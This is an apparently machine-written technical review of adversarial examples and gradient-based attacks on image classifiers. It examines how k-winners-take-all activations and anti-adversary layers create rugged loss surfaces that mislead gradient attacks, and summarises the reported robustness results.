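# Adversarial robustness of deterministic defences with rugged loss surfaces

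## Adversarial examples, gradient attacks and rugged loss surfaces

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker changes the pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and the network returns a wrong label. A defence is any change to the network, its training or its input processing that aims to stop this.

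A deterministic (also called "non-stochastic") defence always gives the same output for the same input, whereas many other defences add randomness so that the attacker cannot predict exactly what the network will compute. Some deterministic defences work by making the loss surface rugged. The loss is a number that is high when the network's output is far from the correct label, and the loss surface is the loss of a fixed network as a function of its input. A rugged surface has dense jumps or fluctuations at scales smaller than the change an attacker may make, so its slope is a poor guide for attackers, who usually follow the slope to find damaging changes. The two main cases are k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), a discontinuous replacement for a standard component inside the network, and the anti-adversary layer, which shifts the input before it reaches the classifier.

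### Adversarial examples and threat models

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the perturbation of an image that most increased a network's prediction error. They found perturbations that people could hardly see but that changed the network's label, and the same perturbations could fool a second network trained on different data. The subject is still open, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same puzzle of a network that labels one picture "Panda" and gives a different label to a picture that looks identical.

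For a classifier f and an input x with true label y, an adversarial example is usually defined as an input x′ such that the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is small and f(x′) ≠ y. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) also uses this definition. The attacker seeks any wrong label in an untargeted attack and a specific label in a targeted one.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that linearity is enough to explain why tiny changes to an input can matter. Suppose a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, and every input is shifted by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The output moves by εmn, which grows with n even though no single input moves by more than ε. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three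 colour channels, so n = 3,072, and a shift of about 0.031 per value moves the output by roughly 96 times the average weight magnitude. Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because its expected product with the weights is zero. An attacker therefore needs to know which way to shift each input, and the gradient normally provides this information.

A threat model is the set of assumptions under which a defence is claimed to work, including how much the attacker may change an input. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Most work defines capabilities with an ℓp threat model, in which the attacker may choose any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this limits the change to each pixel value separately. The common setting for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, which lets each colour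 value move up or down by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Carlini and colleagues concede that the ℓp model is highly limited and matches real threats badly, but they defend it because it is exact enough to test and because a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

Evaluations usually assume one of two levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the architecture, the weights and every detail of the defence, while a black-box attacker lacks the model's internals and can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. White-box access is the most common setting for evaluations, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), because it permits the strongest attacks. This setting also follows Kerckhoffs' principle, the security engineering rule that designers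 should assume the enemy knows the mechanism. Unlike a randomised defence, which can hide its random draws from a white-box attacker, a deterministic defence makes no random draws.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack. Ideally, it would be the share that survives *every* allowed perturbation, which is how *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for defences, defines it. But the paper notes that computing this ideal figure is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so researchers use the result of an attack as an upper bound. A robust accuracy of 60% means that a particular attack failed on 60% of the images. Those images may have no adversarial examples within ε, or the attack may have been bad at finding them.

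### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs the loss. Write L(z, y) for the loss at input z with true label y. The attack starts from a random point z in the allowed set around the clean image x and repeats one update:

z ← Proj[ z + α · sign(∇L(z, y)) ]

Here ∇L(z, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which a white-box attacker computes by backpropagation. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component, which gives the direction of steepest ascent under the ℓ∞ norm, and α is the step size. Proj clips any pixel value that is more than ε from its original back to that limit. This attack extends the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes a single step of size ε from x.

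Each update relies on a first-order approximation: for a small step s, L(z + s, y) ≈ L(z, y) + s · ∇L(z, y). The gradient describes the loss surface only in an infinitesimal neighbourhood of z, but PGD uses it to choose a step of finite length. The approximation therefore has to hold over the length of a step, though not across the whole allowed set, because PGD computes a fresh gradient after each move. It only has to get enough of the gradient's signs right, because the update doesn't use the sizes.

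In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran projected gradient descent (PGD) on ordinary networks from many random starting points and found that the loss rose fairly steadily and levelled off after a small number of steps. With 100,000 restarts around each of five images per dataset, the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, although the points PGD reached lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD, and hence that a network which withstands PGD withstands all such attacks. That inference depends on the loss surface being well-behaved, as the ones they examined were, and a rugged defence removes that condition.

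A one-dimensional example shows that a small ripple in the loss can mislead a gradient attack. Let the loss be u + 0.01 · sin(1000u), where u is the size of the perturbation. The ripple changes the loss by at most 0.01, and going from u = 0 to u = 0.031 still raises the loss to about 0.027. But the derivative is 1 + 10 · cos(1000u), which swings between −9 and 11 and is negative at about 47% of all points. The slope at a random point is therefore barely better than a coin toss at indicating which direction to move, even though the upward trend that makes the attack possible is almost intact. Smaller steps do not help, because the attack then climbs to the top of the nearest ripple and stays there.

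Jumps in the loss surface also make gradients less useful to an attack. If the surface consists of smooth pieces separated by jumps, the gradient within each piece is correct but contains no information about the jumps, even when they account for most of the change in the loss.

### Adversarial training

The defence against which others usually have to compare themselves is adversarial training. Instead of fitting the network to clean images, one fits it to the worst perturbed versions of them. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

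min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, S for the set of allowed perturbations, and E for the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation is training. In practice PGD approximates the inner problem at every training step, which makes the procedure expensive, since each PGD step costs another backward pass through the network.

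Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network they trained in this way, and the figure has held up well. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested a network of the same type with an attack that uses no gradients. They measured 47% accuracy under PGD, a gradient attack, and 51% under the gradient-free attack, which beat PGD on only 0.2% of the images. If misleading gradients had been obscuring adversarial examples, the gradient-free attack should have found many more.

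Adversarial training can go wrong, though, when the inner attack is weak. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from its first-order prediction anywhere within the allowed set:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x) |

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the gap between the actual loss and the loss predicted from the gradient was on the order of 10 for networks trained against one or two PGD steps, and on the order of 0.1 for networks trained against four or more. A network that spreads its confidence evenly over ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3, so a gap of 10 means that the gradient is almost useless for predicting the loss. The networks trained with one or two steps acquired a convoluted loss surface by accident, because training rewarded them for defeating a short attack and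 bending the surface was one way to do it.

### Gradient obfuscation and its three kinds

Gradient obfuscation, or gradient masking, makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all claimed to be robust to white-box attacks but without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscation. The paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, within each defence's own threat model. The paper also sorted the obfuscation into three kinds.

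Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. The encoded value changes only in steps, so the gradient between steps is zero. Its designers had found 50% robust accuracy at ε = 0.031 without adversarial training. When Athalye and colleagues computed gradients using a smooth approximation of the encoding, accuracy fell to 0%.

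Stochastic gradients come from randomised defences, where the network or the input changes from one run to the next. The gradient from a single run is based on only one random draw, so it may be a bad estimate of the typical gradient.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence repeatedly feeds its output back in as input. Backpropagation then multiplies a long chain of factors, and the product shrinks towards zero or grows very large. PixelDefend searches near the input for a more probable image before classifying it. Its reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 46%, which fell to 9% when Athalye and colleagues bypassed the search in the gradient calculation.

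The remedy for stochastic gradients is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker runs the defence n times on the same input, with fresh random draws r₁, …, rₙ, and averages:

g = (1/n) · Σ ∇L(f_rᵢ(x), y)

This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so g approximates the gradient of the expected loss. It takes few samples. Athalye and colleagues needed only ten draws per step to reduce accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031 against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Another defence randomly resizes and pads the image. Its designers' strongest attack had left accuracy at 32.8%, and EOT reduced it to 0%.

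EOT does not help against a deterministic defence. There is no r to sample, so all n gradients are identical, and averaging them gives the attacker the original gradient for n times the computation. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) write in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* that EOT has no "spatial awareness". It improves the estimate of the gradient at x but provides no information about the gradient at x + δ. On a rugged surface, the attacker needs this information about neighbouring points, so attacks on rugged defences sample around the input and smooth the loss.

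Researchers disagree about where rugged deterministic defences belong in the scheme. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) argue that their network does not obfuscate the gradient, because it leaves the gradient undefined at densely spread inputs instead of hiding it. Eustratiadis and colleagues treat ruggedness as a previously unrecognised form of obfuscation. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng's claim is hard to reconcile with the wording of Athalye and colleagues, who count nonexistent gradients as shattered and also include networks of differentiable operations in which following the gradient does not maximise the loss globally.

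Screening by type does not reliably catch such defences either. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers from RobustBench if they have zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at inference time, because these classifiers often defeat standard attacks without being robust. These criteria would not exclude a k-WTA network, which has none of those features.

### Removing adversarial examples or hiding them

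Uesato and colleagues turned the worry behind all this into a definition. Let the true adversarial risk be the average loss under the worst allowed perturbation, and the measured risk be the average loss under the perturbations that some particular attack finds. The difference is the model's obscurity to that attack:

obscurity = true risk − measured risk

Obscurity, the gap between true and measured risk, is never negative, because no attack can do more damage than the strongest possible one. A defence can lower the measured risk by removing adversarial examples, which lowers the true risk, or by hiding them from the attack, which raises obscurity. Readers cannot tell which happened from the measured risk alone. In a replication by Uesato and colleagues, a denoising defence that had won a competition kept 75% accuracy on the ImageNet photograph dataset under an attack built for the undefended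 network. When they ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%, so all 75 percentage points had been due to obscurity.

Making adversarial examples hard to find is a reasonable aim. Mądry and colleagues say defence research seeks networks without adversarial examples "or at least" ones in which an adversary cannot find them easily. They compare this to cryptography, which also protects only against attackers with limited computing power. But cryptographers rely on problems that have resisted long public effort by every known method, whereas a defence that defeats gradient-following has been shown to be hard to attack by only one method. Slowing the attacker down also counts for little. Athalye and colleagues observe that a defence is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

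Citing work that finds robustness at odds with accuracy, Xiao and colleagues considered adversarial examples intrinsically difficult to eliminate. They asked instead whether one could design a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated". They knew that Athalye and colleagues had broken earlier defences of this kind, but expected theirs to hold because they knew of no smooth approximation to a k-WTA network that an attacker could use. By their own account, then, the adversarial examples still exist within the same ε, and the network's robustness depends on whether an attacker who does not rely on the gradient at a single point can find them.

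## How k-winners-take-all makes a network discontinuous

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and passes the results through an activation function, which determines what reaches the next layer. The usual activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU has a kink at zero but no jump, so a tiny change in the input produces only a small change in the output. Xiao and colleagues replaced ReLU with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which does have jumps, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

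### The activation function

Let y be the list of N numbers that a layer produces. The k-WTA activation is

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise.

If several entries tie for k-th place, the one with the lowest index wins. The winners keep their values, whereas units in the winner-take-all networks that neuroscientists studied in the 1980s could only output true or false.

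Under k-WTA, a unit with a large value can still be set to zero because another unit's value has risen above it, whereas a ReLU unit passes on any positive value regardless of the other units.

Because layers differ in size, the designer chooses a sparsity ratio γ between 0 and 1 instead of a fixed k, and a layer with N values keeps k = ⌊γN⌋ of them (γN rounded down). Xiao and colleagues used one γ for the whole network because varying it by layer brought no clear gain. In an image network, a layer's output is usually a block of C channels, each a grid of H × W values. They flatten this block and choose the winners from all C · H · W values together, which worked better in their tests than alternatives such as choosing winners within each channel. A layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values has N = 65,536, so at γ = 0.1 it keeps 6,553 of them.

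Finding the k largest of N values takes time proportional to N, as ReLU does, because an algorithm can find the k-th largest value without sorting the list and then compare every other value with it.

Standard optimisers can train a k-WTA network, but training converges slowly when γ is 0.2 or less. At these values, each image uses only a small part of the network, and different images use different parts. Xiao and colleagues therefore lowered γ gradually. To reach γ = 0.1 without adversarial training, they trained at γ = 0.2 for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), then reduced γ by 0.005 every two epochs.

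### The jump when two values swap

Let W be the weight matrix of the next layer, and let Wᵢ be the column of W that multiplies the i-th value. The next layer receives the sum of Wᵢyᵢ over the k winners. Now let y change smoothly. The set of winners stays the same until the k-th largest value, yᵢ, and the (k+1)-th largest, yⱼ, change places. At that moment the two are equal, and x* denotes their common value. Immediately before the swap, the sum contains Wᵢx* and nothing from unit j. Immediately after, it contains Wⱼx* and nothing from unit i. The other winners contribute the same as before, so the sum jumps by

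(Wⱼ − Wᵢ) x*

however small the change in y that caused the swap.

For example, a layer might have four values, k = 2, and a single output with weights (1, 1, −2, 0). If the values are (3, 2, 1.99, 0.5), the winners are 3 and 2, and the output is 3 + 2 = 5. If the third value rises from 1.99 to 2.01, the winners become 3 and 2.01, and the output falls to 3 − 4.02 = −1.02. The swap happens at x* = 2, so the formula gives a jump of (−2 − 1) · 2 = −6. The remaining −0.02 comes from the third value's rise from 2 to 2.01 after the swap. With ReLU, all four values would pass through, and the output would move from 1.02 to 0.98.

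The jump doesn't show up in the gradient. At (3, 2, 1.99, 0.5), the derivative of the output with respect to the third value is exactly zero, because the third value isn't a winner and so doesn't affect the output. An attacker who relies on that derivative concludes that changing the third value is pointless, although raising it by 0.02 moves the output by 6.02.

ReLU also switches units on and off, but it does so when a unit's value crosses zero, so the unit's output doesn't jump. k-WTA switches units at the threshold x*, which is usually well above zero in a layer that keeps only its top tenth, so the output jumps between zero and roughly x*. In a deep network, a jump in one layer also changes the values entering the next and may change which units win there.

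### How dense the jumps are

A few isolated jumps would hardly hinder PGD, so the defence needs enough of them that almost any perturbation an attacker tries will cross some. To show that the network has this many, Xiao and colleagues study the activation pattern A(y), the set of positions of the k winners, and ask how far an input must move before the pattern changes.

Their theorem concerns one layer with random weights W, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, and zero bias. With zero bias, brightening or dimming the whole image scales all the layer's values together and leaves their order alone, so only a change in the input's direction counts. They therefore write a second input as x′ = c · (x + d · x⊥), where c is a number and x⊥ is a unit vector perpendicular to x, and measure the change by the perpendicular distance d. If the input has m values and the layer's width N satisfies

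N ≥ C · (m / γβ) · log(m / γβ)

for a sufficiently large constant C, then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ over the random weights,

A(Wx) ≠ A(Wx′) for every x′ with d² / ‖x‖² ≥ β.

If the layer is wide enough, every input that differs from x in direction by more than a small threshold β has a different set of winners, and β shrinks as the layer widens. The proof relies on a wide random layer having many values just above the cut-off and many just below it. For any one x′, the probability that no value above the cut-off changes places with one below it falls exponentially with γN. To cover all directions at once, the proof uses a finite net of sample directions whose number grows exponentially with m. So γN has to outgrow m, which is why the condition contains the ratio m/γ.

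The condition is very demanding for real networks. A CIFAR-10 image has m = 3,072 values. If a typical pixel value is about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 0.031 per value gives d²/‖x‖² of at most about 0.004. With γ = 0.1, the required width is well over 100 million, before multiplying by C. The widest layers of the usual ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, have 65,536 values on CIFAR-10. They are also convolutional, and their weights are no longer random after training. The bound is only a sufficient condition, so the jumps may well be dense in much narrower layers, but the evidence for that comes from experiments. Xiao and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found a spiky surface for k-WTA networks and a much smoother one for ReLU networks.

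The theorem also does not cover the predicted label. A new set of winners changes the values that reach the next layer, but the network's answer may still be right or may become wrong. The theorem therefore does not imply that the ε-neighbourhood of an image is free of adversarial examples. It also does not bound the size of the jumps or rule out a steady underlying upward trend in the loss.

For a single k-WTA layer, the inputs that share an activation pattern form a convex region with flat sides, and the gradient is undefined only on the boundaries between regions. Those boundaries have no volume, so an attacker's current input almost never lies exactly on one, and backpropagation returns an ordinary gradient. k-WTA obstructs PGD because that gradient is valid over only a short distance.

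### Why training still works

Training follows gradients with respect to the weights, and k-WTA makes the loss discontinuous in the weights as well as in the input. These discontinuities don't disrupt training the way they disrupt an attack. Xiao and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that a network has far more weights than input values, so the discontinuities are sparse in the space of weights.

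They support this with a second theorem, again about a single random layer. Take a finite set of inputs x₁, x₂, … of which no two point in the same direction. If the layer is wide enough, then with high probability

A(Wxᵢ) ∩ A(Wxⱼ) = ∅ for all i ≠ j,

so no two inputs share a single winner. Each training image then has its own private set of active units, and the optimiser can adjust the weights that determine one image's label almost without disturbing another's. A weight update changes the activation patterns of only a few images. Since the training loss sums over all images, those few jumps nearly vanish in the total. An attacker, by contrast, works on the loss of one image, where no such sum evens out the jumps.

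The paper also shows that if the patterns are disjoint, the network can produce every desired output exactly. One can pick a winning unit t for each input xᵢ, give it the output weight zᵢ / (Wₜxᵢ), and set all other output weights to zero. Here zᵢ is the desired output and Wₜ is the row of W that feeds unit t. A wide k-WTA layer can therefore fit any set of training labels, including random ones. The result does not apply to images outside the training set or to perturbed copies of training images.

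The formal version of the separation theorem holds k fixed while the layer grows, so γ tends to zero. The actual networks keep γ fixed, which limits how many images can have completely separate patterns. At γ = 0.1, each image activates a tenth of the layer, so at most ten images can have disjoint patterns, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the patterns are weakly correlated instead of fully separate. Their training results are a better argument for trainability, since a network with γ = 0.1 reached 89.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

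### The two effects of the sparsity ratio

Lowering γ makes each jump larger, because the jump is proportional to x*, the k-th largest value in the layer, which rises as k falls. Xiao and colleagues saw this effect in their plots, where networks with a smaller γ had spikier loss surfaces.

Lowering γ also makes the jumps rarer. The width required by the density theorem grows with 1/γ, so at a fixed width and a smaller γ, the input has to move further before the winners change. The attacker has a usable gradient within each of these larger regions between jumps.

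The designers tested the balance on three architectures, lowering γ in stages from 0.2 and attacking each network with 20 steps of PGD. As γ fell to about 0.1, robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy hardly changed. Below that, both fell steeply. The peak near 0.1 fits the account of two opposing effects, although very sparse networks also lose accuracy because too few units are active to represent the data. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under PGD, so the peak marks the γ at which PGD succeeds least often, which may not be the γ that leaves the fewest adversarial examples.

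### The original evaluation

For their main results, Xiao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The ℓ∞ limit was ε = 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.047 for SVHN, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They used four white-box attacks:

- PGD with 40 steps of size 0.003 from a random starting point
- a momentum attack, which adds up gradients from earlier steps, with 20 steps of size 0.003
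- the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the label, with at most 20 iterations in each of five rounds
- DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest wrong label, with 20 steps

They also ran a black-box transfer attack, in which they used PGD to make adversarial examples on a separate network, VGG19, and then tested them on the target.

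They trained each network in four ways. Natural training used only clean images, and adversarial training used an eight-step PGD attack. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that adds a term to balance clean accuracy against robustness, and free adversarial training is a faster variant that takes about as long as natural training. The worst-case figures below are the robust accuracy they reported under the most damaging attack they tried.

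| Dataset and training | ReLU, clean | ReLU, worst case | k-WTA (γ = 0.1), clean | k-WTA (γ = 0.1), worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural | 92.9% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 83.5% | 43.6% | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.7% | 49.8% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-10, free adversarial | 82.6% | 41.6% | 78.4% | 49.1% |
| SVHN, natural | 95.1% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 10.2% |
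| SVHN, adversarial | 84.2% | 42.7% | 79.9% | 56.9% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 84.7% | 47.4% | 81.6% | 58.3% |
| SVHN, free adversarial | 85.9% | 40.8% | 85.5% | 57.7% |

k-WTA has the higher worst-case figure in every row. With natural training the gain is 13.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 on SVHN, which still leaves a network that fails on most images. With adversarial training the gains are 7.1 and 14.2 points, on top of robustness that the ReLU network already had. On MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, a naturally trained k-WTA network kept 62.2% accuracy at ε = 0.3 where the ReLU network kept none, but with adversarial training the two were close, at 96.4% and 95.0%.

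Xiao and colleagues say the change adds no significant overhead, which seems fair for computing time. However, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lost 4.6 points of accuracy on clean images while gaining 7.1 points under attack. At γ = 0.2, the loss was 2.1 points and the gain was 3.8.

The results of the individual attacks on CIFAR-10 are more informative than the worst-case column. Against the adversarially trained ReLU network, the four white-box attacks gave similar results, leaving 43.6% to 46.8% accuracy, and Carlini–Wagner was the strongest. Against the k-WTA network with γ = 0.1, they left 50.7% to 70.4%, and Carlini–Wagner left 64.4%. With natural training, DeepFool reduced the ReLU network to 1.5% but the k-WTA network only to 55.6%, although the momentum attack reduced the same k-WTA network to 13.1%. When attacks that normally agree differ this much, some are missing adversarial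 examples that exist, and even the best may be missing some. All four rely on the gradient at the current point, and none samples nearby points to estimate how the loss changes across the jumps.

The designers also compared k-WTA with local winner-take-all, an older activation that divides a layer into small groups and keeps the largest value in each. It is also discontinuous, but each unit competes only within its group. On ResNet-18, with both activations at a sparsity ratio of 0.1, the naturally trained local version had 82.8% clean and 3.7% worst-case accuracy, against 89.3% and 13.1% for k-WTA. With adversarial training, it had 71.4% and 46.6%, against 78.9% and 50.7%. The order was the same on DenseNet-121 and a wide ResNet. Competition across the whole layer therefore did better against these attacks than competition within groups, and reduced clean accuracy less.

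### Transfer attacks and random noise

If a defence only confuses gradients, an attacker may do better by not using them. Athalye and colleagues had found defences weaker against black-box attacks than against white-box ones, a sign of gradient obfuscation. Xiao and colleagues looked for this sign by making adversarial examples on one network (the source) and testing them on another (the target). When both networks were of the same type, they were trained from different random starting weights. Each entry below is the target's accuracy, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

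| Target network | Source: ReLU | Source: k-WTA | Source: ReLU, adversarially trained | Source: k-WTA, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4.8% | 75.5% | 59.4% | 84.7% |
| k-WTA | 61.2% | 71.2% | 67.8% | 86.4% |
| ReLU, adversarially trained | 62.7% | 80.9% | 61.6% | 78.6% |
| k-WTA, adversarially trained | 79.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 67.2% |

Every transfer attack on a k-WTA network reduced accuracy less than the white-box attacks did. The naturally trained network kept at least 61.2% accuracy under transfer, compared with 13.1% in the white-box tests, and the adversarially trained one kept at least 67.2%, compared with 50.7%. Xiao and colleagues took this as evidence that k-WTA lacks the weakness Athalye and colleagues had described. They also concluded that the adversarial examples of k-WTA and ReLU networks tend to be "disjoint", because few examples from one worked on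 the other.

The results in the table could also have a less favourable explanation. Examples from one naturally trained ReLU network reduced its twin's accuracy to 4.8%, whereas examples from a k-WTA network reduced its twin's accuracy only to 71.2%. Even the ReLU examples lowered that k-WTA twin's accuracy further. Gradient attacks on a k-WTA network may mostly find jumps peculiar to that copy and miss the weaknesses that two copies share, in which case the examples would transfer poorly because the source network's gradients are poor. The table is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because all its examples were produced with PGD.

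Transfer is also among the weaker black-box attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of nine recent defences, describes the original test as weak and not adaptive, and notes that it omits an attacker who has the full training data and can query the network. The study examines k-WTA because of its claimed resistance to black-box attacks, which would have made it the first defence whose gradient masking worked against both white-box and black-box attackers.

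Testing with random noise doesn't use gradients, so gradient obfuscation can't explain the results. When Xiao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the test images, the naturally trained ReLU network's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 27.0%, while that of the k-WTA network with γ = 0.1 fell only from 89.3% to 50.9%. They conjecture that the dense jumps act like noise during training and so make the network less sensitive to it. k-WTA does seem to make a naturally trained network more stable under random noise. After adversarial training, however, k-WTA no longer had this advantage, as the ReLU network kept 73.9% accuracy under the same noise and the k-WTA network 69.8%. Stability under random noise is also a much weaker property than stability under the worst perturbation of a given size.

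### The argument that no substitute gradient exists

Thermometer encoding was defeated with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real network forwards and uses a smooth substitute only to compute the gradient. It worked there because the encoding is a single step at the network's input, and a smooth curve approximates it closely.

Xiao and colleagues expected k-WTA to be harder to approximate because it is applied in every layer. A slight change to the winners in an early layer can completely reorganise the winners in later ones, so an approximation's errors would build up from layer to layer until the substitute no longer resembled the network. An accurate smooth copy of the network therefore seems unlikely, but an attacker only needs a direction that raises the loss somewhat more often than it lowers it, and can find one without a substitute network.

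Tramèr and colleagues chose to attack k-WTA because it was an extreme case of gradient masking, and its success would have contradicted the common view that masking is a fundamental flaw. They broke it by averaging over nearby points to estimate the gradient. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the security-testing library SecML-Torch, now uses k-WTA as its example of a defence that hid adversarial examples without removing them.

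## How anti-adversary layers and training with anti-adversaries work

*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) introduced the anti-adversary layer. Unlike a k-WTA activation, which has to be in the network before training starts, the layer goes in front of an already trained classifier without changing its weights. It has no parameters to train, though it is sometimes loosely called anti-adversarial training.

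An anti-adversary layer shifts the input before classification to raise the classifier's confidence, the opposite of what an attack does. The correct label isn't available at that point, so the layer uses the label the classifier predicts.

### The layer step by step

Let f be the original classifier (the base model), which returns a probability for each class, and let L be the cross-entropy loss. The defended classifier g works as follows:

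ŷ(x) = the class with the highest probability in f(x)

γ(x) = the shift ζ that minimises L(f(x + ζ), ŷ(x))

g(x) = f(x + γ(x))

The layer only approximates the minimisation. It starts from γ = 0 and repeats one update K times:

γ ← γ − α · sign(∇L(f(x + γ), ŷ))

This is the PGD update with the sign reversed and the predicted label in place of the true one. It has no random starting point, so the defence is deterministic. It also has no projection, so only K and α limit the size of the shift. Alfarra and colleagues used K = 2 and α = 0.15 in most of their experiments, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The layer can therefore move each value by up to 0.30, almost ten times the 0.031 that the attacker may use.

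Each prediction takes K + 1 forward passes and K backward passes through the base model. At the usual setting of K = 2, that is three forward passes and two backward passes. The designers call the added computation marginal. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that inference took about eight times as long as with the base model alone.

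### Where the jumps come from

The direction of the shift depends on the predicted label, which changes abruptly at the base model's decision boundary. Suppose the input is a single number x and the base model's log-odds for class A over class B are 20x, so it predicts A when x is positive and B when x is negative. If A is the true class, the base model's loss is log(1 + e^(−20x)). This loss is smooth at the boundary, x = 0, where its value is 0.69 and its slope is −10.

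With the layer in front, the base model receives x + 0.3 for positive x and x − 0.3 for negative x. The loss is 0.0025 just to the right of zero and 6.0025 just to the left. This jump of 6 is the shift times the steepness of the log-odds, 0.3 · 20. The layer leaves the decision boundary at zero, but the loss is nearly flat just to the right of it, with a slope of about −0.05.

In an image, the sign function creates further jumps. When one component of the gradient passes through zero, the layer's step for that pixel value flips from +0.15 to −0.15, so the value the base model receives jumps by 0.30. This can happen far from any decision boundary, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 components that can flip. The surface may therefore be rugged even around an image whose label stays the same throughout the allowed set. Eustratiadis and colleagues plotted a slice of the loss around a correctly classified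 CIFAR-10 image. They count the layer among the defences with rugged surfaces, and their smoothing attack lowers its robust accuracy.

Backpropagation through the layer gives the attacker a misleading gradient. The derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists, so backpropagation treats γ as a constant and returns the base model's gradient at x + γ. That point may differ from the image x by 0.30 in each pixel value. The gradient there may not resemble the gradient at x, and it is close to zero if the shift has brought the model's confidence near 100%.

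### Reported results by type of attacker

Alfarra and colleagues first tested the defence on ordinarily trained networks, against black-box attackers who can read the output scores. They reduced α to 0.01 and used two attacks, NES and Bandits, that estimate a gradient from the scores. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, NES with 10,000 queries reduced accuracy to 4.8% for the base model and 72.7% for the defended one, while Bandits reduced it to 17.2% and 86.4%. On 500 ImageNet images, accuracy under NES was 21.0% without the defence and 66.0% with it, and under Bandits it was 58.2% and 74.4%. The defence did not change clean accuracy. A rival defence that adds small random noise to each input did nearly as well against Bandits but kept only 25.5% accuracy against NES on CIFAR-10.

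The defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.5% to 86.4% when Bandits had 10,000 queries instead of 5,000, even though extra queries shouldn't help the defender. The difference is only nine images, but it is consistent with an attack that was making almost no progress.

The designers then added the layer to five networks that others had trained for robustness, and attacked them with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Three of the attacks use gradients. Two of these are versions of PGD with different losses, and the third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth attack, Square, is a random search that uses only the network's scores. The table gives each network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without and with the layer.

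| Base model's training | Best gradient attack | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.1% → 77.1% | 53.1% → 71.7% | 53.1% → 71.7% |
| ImageNet-Pre | 55.3% → 78.8% | 62.4% → 78.5% | 55.3% → 76.0% |
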